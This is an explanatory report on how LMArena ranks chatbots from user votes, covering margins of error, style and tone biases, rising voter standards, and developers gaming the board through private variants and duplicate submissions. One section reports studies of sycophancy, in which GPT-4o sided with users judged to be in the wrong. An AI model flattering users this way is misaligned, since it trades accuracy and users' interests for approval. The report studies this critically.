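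Arena corrects for other biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted those votes. Arena found that these users favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. It added a term for each bias to estimate how much that bias helps a reply to win and keep the advantage out of the model's score. Arena uses the same technique to adjust for the style of replies.

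LMArena's open-source Python package, *Arena-Rank*, computes the leaderboards, including the reweighting and the margins of error. Anyone can run it on the votes that Arena has published. Those are only a fraction of all the votes, so outsiders can check the method but can't recompute the full live ranking.

### Margins of error and shared ranks

Arena used to estimate its margins by bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples from its votes, computing the scores for each sample and measuring how much the scores varied. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same margins with far less computation. Chiang and colleagues had already recommended a "sandwich" formula, which remains valid for large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right.

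Such formulas normally treat votes as independent, but Arena's votes are not entirely independent. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models. If those people have strong and consistent tastes, the true uncertainty could be larger than the published margins.

Small leads take many votes to confirm. A model with a 13-point lead is expected to win 51.87% of decisive votes, only 1.87 percentage points above an even split. The 95% margin of error on *n* direct votes is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which falls to 1.87 points when *n* is roughly 2,750. Even with that many votes, the observed lead would be too small to confirm about half the time, and an 80% chance of confirming it would take about 5,600 votes. If 36% of votes name no winner, as in Chen and colleagues' data, then 2,750 decisive votes require about 4,300 votes in total. Arena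 can need fewer direct votes because results against shared opponents also help to separate the two models.

To allow for this uncertainty, Arena works out a range of possible ranks for each model. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. Arena's text leaderboard in late 2026 began like this:

| Order by score | Score and margin | Interval | Votes | Possible ranks |
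|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| Second | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| Third | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| Fourth | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |

The fourth model's interval ends at 1,513, which is below the intervals of the first two models but overlaps the third's, so its best possible rank is third. The leaderboard still numbers the models in order of score, and Arena prints the range of possible ranks in a separate column called "Rank Spread".

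The rule is a conservative way to declare a winner. The second and third models are 11 points apart, and their intervals just touch, so both could be first. But if their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 6²), or about 8 points, so a direct test would separate them. Some caution is reasonable when a leaderboard compares hundreds of models, because a few will look better than they are by luck.

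### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and fitted the scores again. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

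In both votes, a much weaker model had beaten one of the GPT-4 versions. In one, a student had asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the suggestions from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, though many of them had no particular connection to C++. An upset like this moves the scores more than an expected defeat, because a vote's effect depends on how far the result differs from the prediction.

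The two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, so their order meant little. Intervals are supposed to show this, but ranks based on them were also fragile. Huang and colleagues needed to remove only 29 votes, or 0.05%, to change which models shared first place.

These are worst cases, because the votes were chosen for their effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and when they removed a random 0.1%, it did so in 97% of trials. The problem is not limited to language models. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a Bradley–Terry ranking of the NBA.

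MT-Bench's ranking was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully designed questions explain the difference. That may be right, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, so its leader may have had a wider lead. Another of their tests supports this second explanation. When they removed every Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 further removals instead of two.

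### What a single score leaves out

An Arena score has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Arena has to fix the scale arbitrarily. For the rankings that Huang and colleagues studied, it set Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114. The difference between a model with 1,500 points and one with 1,200 therefore means only that voters should prefer the first about 85% of the time, not that it is 25% better.

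The score also doesn't measure whether either reply was good. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average score of the models in Arena's comparisons rose by 245 points, according to Chen and colleagues. Yet users rejected both replies in 20.6% of comparisons at the end of the period, compared with 19.4% at the start. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of comparisons in which users rejected both replies rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose for individual voters, which suggests that people's standards rose as the models improved. A rising score is good evidence that newer models beat older ones, but it doesn't mean that users are more satisfied.

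A model's advantage also varies with the kind of prompt, which a single number can't show. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an LLM judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those are leads of nearly 600 points and about 23 points. Samples of 30 are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The overall gap between two such models therefore depends on how often visitors ask about each topic.

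Arena therefore publishes separate rankings by subject and difficulty. The tenant's eviction question would count towards "Legal & Government", one of eight occupational categories introduced in November 2025. A model's rank can change between categories, but it is less certain in those with fewer votes. In one of the smaller categories, a Meta model that was third overall came eighth. It had only 1,945 votes there, and its possible ranks ran from 1 to 26. The leader of another category had 605 votes and a margin of ±25 points. Narrower categories are closer to the tenant's kind of question, but they often don't show which model is best at it.

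Users' combined preferences may not form a ranking, even on a single prompt. For example, one user might rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is two to one.

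*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank replies at random, the chance of at least one such cycle approaches certainty as the number of replies grows. Real users do not rank at random, so this result doesn't show how common cycles are on Arena. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined real votes on a selection of Arena models and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time. But the models did not form a total order, in which each model beats all those below it. Some violations of that order could be noise, since a few votes can tip the result for a closely matched pair.

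The formula can also fail when the votes contain no cycle. It requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested a version of this requirement, known as Luce's axiom, on Arena's votes and found that it does not hold for related versions of a model. The predicted odds between such versions can be wrong even if the leaderboard ranks both correctly. Someone deciding whether to upgrade to a new version should therefore look at direct votes between the old and new versions, if there are enough of them, rather than the difference in their scores.

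## What users reward when they vote

A preference vote records which of two replies a person liked better, but not why. The winning reply may have been more accurate, or it may have been longer, better laid out or more flattering. Votes are good evidence of capability only if people tend to prefer the replies that are actually better.

### How well votes match expert judgment

The main evidence for trusting votes is a 2024 check by Chiang and colleagues. They randomly selected 160 Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same replies without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

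| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users agreed with each expert | 72.8% and 77.8% | 73.8% and 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with each expert | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues consider this level of agreement high. They think the experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer, and that users agreed with the experts less often mostly because the users made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

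GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons, so users and experts would often have agreed by chance. Suppose every verdict is a win or a loss, and a user and the first expert each picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B as often as they really did, but without looking at the replies. They would have agreed on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of the comparisons. They actually agreed on 72.8%. With the second expert, chance gives 73%, and the actual figure was 77.8%. On the comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo, agreement was above chance by about 7 points with the first expert and 12 with the second. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about a particular pair of replies, even though the votes as a whole favoured the same model as the experts did.

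Users' votes also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead over Llama-2-13B than the experts' verdicts did, about 250 points on Arena's scale compared with 330 to 370. Careless voting would have this effect, because someone who votes at random gives each model about half the wins. That shrinks every lead but doesn't change the order of the models, and collecting more votes makes up for the lost precision. A taste that many voters share is a more serious problem. If people generally like long replies, the models that write them benefit every time, and collecting more votes makes the ranking look more certain without correcting the error.

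Chiang and colleagues also checked whether Arena's prompts were varied enough to support a general ranking. A clustering program sorted the prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1% of them. When GPT-4 judged the answers, a set of challenging prompts from these topics separated the best commercial models from the best open ones more clearly than MT-Bench did.

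### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, the small model GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although anecdotal experience suggested that Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran Arena, examined whether presentation explained such results. It added features of the replies to the Bradley–Terry model, a method called style control:

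log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* is the difference between the two replies in one feature, and each *γ* is the effect of that feature on the vote. The four features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then rescaled so that the effects of different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words matter more in a short reply. A reply of 40 words against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02.

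The fit estimates each model's strength and the style effects together, so the estimated effect of length doesn't simply reflect some strong models writing long replies. The evidence for that effect comes largely from variation among each model's own replies, such as whether GPT-4o-mini wins more often when its reply is longer than usual.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a *γ* of 0.249. An advantage of one standard deviation in length multiplied a reply's odds of winning by about 1.28, which is equivalent to roughly 43 points on Arena's scale. Lists, headers and bold text were worth about 5 points or less each. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the estimated effect of lists more than tripled, because long replies tend to contain more lists.

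Bold text mattered more on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive votes from the site. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning when bold text was considered alone, 19% after controlling for other formatting, and 11% after also controlling for length and language. The figure for length was 8.3%. Varied vocabulary, measured by the number of different words in each stretch of 50, had the largest positive effect, at 16.8%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with LMSYS's because the two analyses scale the features differently.

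Users can see bold text before they read a reply. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French site's data, warns that some users may not read both replies carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was much less strongly linked to votes in conversations of several turns, while the link between vocabulary and votes hardly changed. One possible explanation is that people who read more pay less attention to formatting. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may be different kinds of people or have different kinds of questions.

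Users also like enthusiasm. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a Google model labelled the tone of replies, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models wrote the positive replies. Positive tone still had a strong effect in a regression that controlled for each model's strength.

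### What style control changes, and what it can remove

Style control moved several well-known models in LMSYS's 2024 analysis. "Hard prompts" is Arena's separate ranking for more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall rank before and after | Rank on hard prompts before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
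| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

A version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT was first in both rankings. When Arena later controlled for tone and emoji as well, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

The French ranking changed even more. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. Adding length and language to a statistical model that already included formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. When dozens of language models have similar scores, even a small effect of presentation on each vote can move one of them many places.

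The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one, because longer replies can be more useful. Suppose model A leads model B by 30 points and its replies are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control would subtract about 43 points and leave A 13 points behind. That is reasonable if A pads its replies. But if they are longer because they tell the tenant how much notice her landlord must give and where to file an objection, she was right to prefer them, and the adjustment penalises A for being more useful. The regression cannot distinguish these cases, because longer replies win more often in both.

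LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make a reply both longer and more accurate. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Showing people the same content in different formats would isolate the effect of presentation, which ordinary votes can't do.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment brought the French ranking closer to external benchmarks, and their comparisons did not show that the adjusted rankings measure capability better. They recommend publishing both versions, as Arena already does for its text, vision, search and document rankings. A large gap between a model's two ranks is a warning that its position depends on presentation, but readers can't tell from the gap which rank is more accurate.

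Longer replies can also contain worse advice. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined replies to written clinical cases and found that the preferred replies were systematically longer, but that replies with higher preference scores tended to score lower on the parts of the marking scheme most important for safety.

### Whether voters notice errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers that contained deliberate flaws. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reader can see a grammatical mistake or a missing paragraph at once, but usually has to check another source to discover that a date or a dosage is wrong.

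Checking is harder still when the reply is a long report. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let 779 people submit their own data and questions, then compare complete analyses by two anonymous models. The PDF reports averaged about 13 pages. Across 2,038 votes, a one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, and the same advantage in tables by 1.58. These estimates control for which models wrote the reports and for other features such as length and running time. Word count had no clear effect of its own.

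Figures and tables may well improve an analysis, so Sun and colleagues also looked for cases where appearance and correctness conflicted. They asked three LLM judges to assess 500 of the comparisons. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these cases, while the individual judges chose it in 68% to 78%. In one survival analysis (a study of the time until an event such as death), all three judges disagreed with the user's choice. Two of them explained that the report they preferred handled incomplete follow-up properly and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

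This evidence suggests but does not prove that good charts hide bad statistics. With 37 cases, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the users' choices are consistent with chance. The comparison also favours the judges, because their own assessments decided which report counted as more correct. Having independent experts check the analyses would be a better test.

When users gave reasons for their votes, they cited completeness in 60.9% of cases and accuracy in 48.5%. Users care about accuracy, but their reasons reflect what they believed about the reports. Someone who misses an error can vote for the less accurate report because it seems more accurate.

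### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

People asking for advice may also misjudge a reply because they want it to support them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested its effect on 2,405 people in the United States.

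In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. Each participant read one reply, which either supported or criticised the poster. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

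In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after a sycophantic reply, mostly on seven-point scales.

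| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

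Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and often described it as objective or fair. A warmer tone did not significantly change how right participants felt they were, so the effect came from the agreement rather than the friendly wording. Believing an AI had written the reply lowered their rating of its quality but didn't make it less persuasive.

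The results show clearly that people rate agreement more highly than disapproval. They are weaker evidence of how users choose between the replies they would normally see, because the experiments had no neutral condition. A reply that sympathised with the user but raised the other person's point of view might have scored as well as the sycophantic one. The live chats also covered ambiguous conflicts in which no outsider had judged who was at fault, so the supportive model may sometimes have been right.

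Participants also saw only one kind of reply, whereas an Arena voter sees two together. Seeing a critical reply next to a flattering one might help voters notice the flattery, or they might still prefer the flattering reply. The experiments don't show which is more likely, but they do show that a high rating for personal advice can accompany a worse outcome, which matters to any developer that trains on ratings. The imagined disputes used a version of GPT-4o from before the 2025 update that users criticised as overly sycophantic.

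### How voters' standards rise

Even voters with sound judgment may become harder to please over time. In their November 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested for this using 1,260,967 Arena votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. They included only dated versions that companies publish as fixed and models whose trained parameters are public. They compared each pair with itself over time, so a changing mix of models could not produce a trend.

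The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 1.71 points a month, which was large relative to its average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Over the 7.4 months of data from 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the estimated change in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was zero, give or take 1.9 points.

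A voter rejects both replies when even the better one falls below what she will accept. More rejections could mean that she expects more, that she has become better at spotting flaws, or that the replies are worse. Chen and colleagues call either of the first two changes becoming "pickier". To find out whether the replies had got worse, they tested several possible causes:

- **Harder prompts.** The records contain no prompt text, but they do contain the language, length and type of each request and seven difficulty tags assigned by a language model. Allowing for these reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy, single-turn English prompts it was 1.30.
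- **Changes in how companies ran the models.** A company can change a fixed model's instructions or length limit. The trend was still 1.16 points among pairs of models whose replies had kept a stable length, and 2.12 among pairs with public parameters.
- **Changes to the website.** Programmers changed the code for Arena's voting page 56 times. Measured only within the periods between changes, the trend was 1.03 points a month.
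- **Different voters.** Among people who voted over at least a month, the same person's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same person judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month.

New voters also became harsher over time. For the same pair of models, each month's new voters were 1.25 percentage points more likely than the previous month's to reject both replies in their first recorded vote. They had no earlier votes on Arena, so they probably brought higher expectations from using AI elsewhere. But seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

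The check on prompts is the least certain of these. People who learn what models can do may ask harder questions in ways the tags miss, and following the same person over time doesn't rule this out. The researchers also identified voters by network address, which more than one person can share. Rising standards are the most plausible explanation because the trend held in so many subsets, but a direct test would be to have people rate the same saved replies months apart.

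Chen and colleagues correct for monthly shifts in how often users reject replies by keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons as references. If rejections of the reference pairs rise by six points while rejections of another model's replies rise by seven, only the extra point suggests that something happened to that model. They tried this on 18 frequently judged models, estimating each month's shift only from pairs that did not include the model in question. After this correction, the average trend in rejections fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

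The correction works for any drift the models share, including drift from harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that standards caused the drift. Developers should sometimes keep the uncorrected figure too, because if people now need more from a model, their dissatisfaction is real even though the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

### Who votes and what they ask

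Arena's voters choose to take part. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes judged a first reply rather than a long collaboration.

The site has since grown, and in 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Its users are probably a broader group now, but a large sample isn't necessarily representative. Users cast only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site doesn't normally ask them to vote in one-model chats, and the people who vote may differ from those who don't. Frequent voters also have more influence. In Chen and colleagues' data, the 6% of voters who were active for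 at least a month cast 29% of the votes.

The 600 topics show that Arena's prompts are varied, but Chiang and colleagues warned that prompts from a public chat site might not reflect how models are used inside companies or in specialised fields. Privacy is one likely reason, because Arena's users had to agree to the public release of their data. A lawyer with a confidential contract had good reason to stay away, and the tenant might have hesitated to paste in her lease.

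Arena's decisions also affect the mix of requests. In May 2026 it began counting converted one-model chats, which it says contain longer and harder requests, with more coding and more detailed instructions. A model that is good at coding could therefore rise in the overall ranking even if neither the model nor users' preferences had changed.

A site for a narrower public can represent that public better, but its rankings need the same care. On Compar:IA, three models from the French company Mistral ranked in the top nine before any adjustment. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting alone, the three models fell to 15th, 24th and 33rd. French users may have valued how these models write French, how they format their replies, or both, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

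## How model developers can influence a public ranking

A developer can influence its models' rankings on Arena by choosing which versions of a model to test there, which one to release and what data to train on. These choices became controversial in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and a group of researchers published a long critique of the site.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta submitted a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena's leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", from the one that people could download. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena described the submitted version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer. Arena released the results of more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

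The votes for the experimental version may all have been sincere, but the model people could download was a different one. Part of the experimental version's appeal was its presentation, since it was one of the models that fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for tone and emoji.

### Testing many versions and releasing one

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested many more versions than the public knew about. The paper analysed about two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the team began investigating after a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

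"The Leaderboard Illusion" used about 5,800 comparisons collected from Arena between January and March 2025 to identify anonymous models. It found 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google. It found another 16 from Meta in Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. It found none from academic laboratories. A developer could see how each variant scored, withdraw the weaker variants and release the best one.

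Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. Arena had therefore published its policy on private testing without spelling out that developers could test many variants at once.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test variants if the site had capacity, and that since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Four of the nine were submissions for the critique. Before that, Cohere had never tested a private variant, and its researchers only learned that other developers were doing so when they asked Arena about something else. Arena's figures are good evidence that it didn't turn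 Cohere away, but they don't show that every developer knew it could ask for private tests.

Arena first responded publicly that it publishes only the released model's score, so companies can't simply report their highest score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this misses the main problem, which is that a company can look at all its private scores and then release whichever model scored highest.

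### How much the best score exaggerates

Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 variants that each have a true score of 1,500, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 8 points. Some will score above 1,500 by luck and others below. The expected excess of the best score over the true one is

*σ* × E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)]

where *σ* is the standard error, *k* is the number of variants and each *Z* is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 27 variants the expected maximum is 2.0, so the best one should read about 1,516.

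| Variants tested | Expected maximum of *Z* | Excess if *σ* is 8 points | Excess if *σ* is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18.0 | 11.2 |

Picking the best of several variants raises a model's score much less when each variant has more votes. Messing (2026) estimated this effect in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* by repeatedly resampling 4,676 real Arena comparisons. With a median of 163 votes per model, picking the best of 27 variants added 45 points. Messing projects that this falls to 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model joining the live leaderboard. Arena's analysis gives about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both figures imply a standard error of about 5 points, so they agree closely.

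Arena calls such boosts minimal. But in late 2026, only 29 points separated first place from tenth on its text leaderboard, so a 10-point boost could easily move a model up several places.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains. Their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose rather than measured on the site. That objection is sound, so the lower estimates are better evidence of the size of the bias.

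In the simulation, the variants could also differ in true strength, so part of a gain could be real. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is still 8. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 8²), or 17, and the highest should be about 34 points above the average. On average, 15²/17² of that lead, or about 26.5 points, is real, and the other 7.5 points are luck. The company has found a version that Arena's voters prefer, and Arena argues that helping developers do this is good, but the company still has an advantage over one that submitted only one version.

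As new votes come in, the part of a score due to luck shrinks, while any real improvement remains. Suppose luck adds 16 points to a score based on 1,500 test votes. If Arena pools those with 1,500 votes cast after the release, the expected excess falls to 8 points, and after 13,500 new votes it falls to 1.6. Arena is therefore right that selection bias fades, but the bias is greatest at launch, when a high rank attracts the most attention. Arena's practice at the time was to announce a new model's score after 2,000 votes, including those from private testing.

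The bias doesn't fade in the same way if a leaderboard replaces its voters with one LLM judge, because more comparisons don't average out the peculiarities of one judge and one set of instructions. In Messing's projection, the best of 27 variants would still gain 41 points at 3,464 comparisons. Averaging over three judges and five wordings of the instructions would reduce the gain to 7 points.

### Identical models with different scores

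Cohere's researchers tested the effect on Arena by submitting Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that there was no evidence of a real difference because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped.

Both sides are right about this experiment. The copies were identical, so the gap had to be noise, but a company can exploit that noise by keeping only the better result. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. That gap is harder to attribute to chance alone, and a company choosing between the two would probably have gained some real quality along with some luck.

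Companies can benefit from noise without any private testing. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can raise its chance of coming first by publicly entering copies of one model, even if every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Each copy gets its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. Adding a copy also changes the other models' scores, because they have a new opponent, but this effect is small when there are many votes. Copying helps if the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of coming first, which is common when competition is close. When the paper was written, Arena's top model was beating the twentieth only 58% of the time.

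Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both get the lower of their two scores. Suppose a company ranks copy A of a model above copy B, and the votes give A 1,500 points and B 1,510. Both would score 1,500, so the company would gain nothing from B's luck. Hays and colleagues prove that the method nearly eliminates the benefit of submitting copies. In their simulations, it also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers ranked some of their own models wrongly.

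### Who receives the data

Private variants give a developer data as well as scores. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every request Arena sends to that model. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample.

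Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models took part in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%.

| Type of model | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| Proprietary | 61.4% |
| Open-weight (83 models whose trained parameters anyone can download) | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source (41 models) | 8.9% |

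Arena said the critique undercounted open models by leaving out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the correct figure at 40.9%. The last two rows add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers but used "open" to mean different things.

The shares were unequal partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies happen to make many of them. This is a reasonable way to run a popular website, but it also gives companies that are already ahead more material for improving their next models.

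### Whether the data helps

To find out how useful this material is, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. All three had the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a stored set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

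| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, rising by 112%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is not the same as Arena, because its requests are fixed and no person votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on existing models and might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is convincing evidence that this data helps a model with the kind of request Arena's users make, but it doesn't establish how many points or places the model would gain on the live site.

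Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model got better at Arena's requests without getting better in general. They may be right, but chat data might also make a model more useful to people without raising its MMLU score. A test on real requests from another chat service would have been more informative than MMLU.

Some live requests repeat earlier ones. In about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena, around 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with plenty of recent data can therefore train on some of next month's questions, a milder form of the contamination that affects fixed benchmarks. Arena's limit on repeated prompts reduces this problem but can't remove requests that are similar but not identical.

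### Models that stop appearing

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, most of them without any announcement. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and about 88% of open ones. The two groups differed much more in how often their models appeared in comparisons.

Removing a model can distort the ranking if users' requests change afterwards. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% of the time on the other. Halfway through, most requests switched to the second task. If D was removed before the switch, its early losses still counted, but it could not win later comparisons on the second task. D then ranked too low and B too high, and the other two models were also misplaced.

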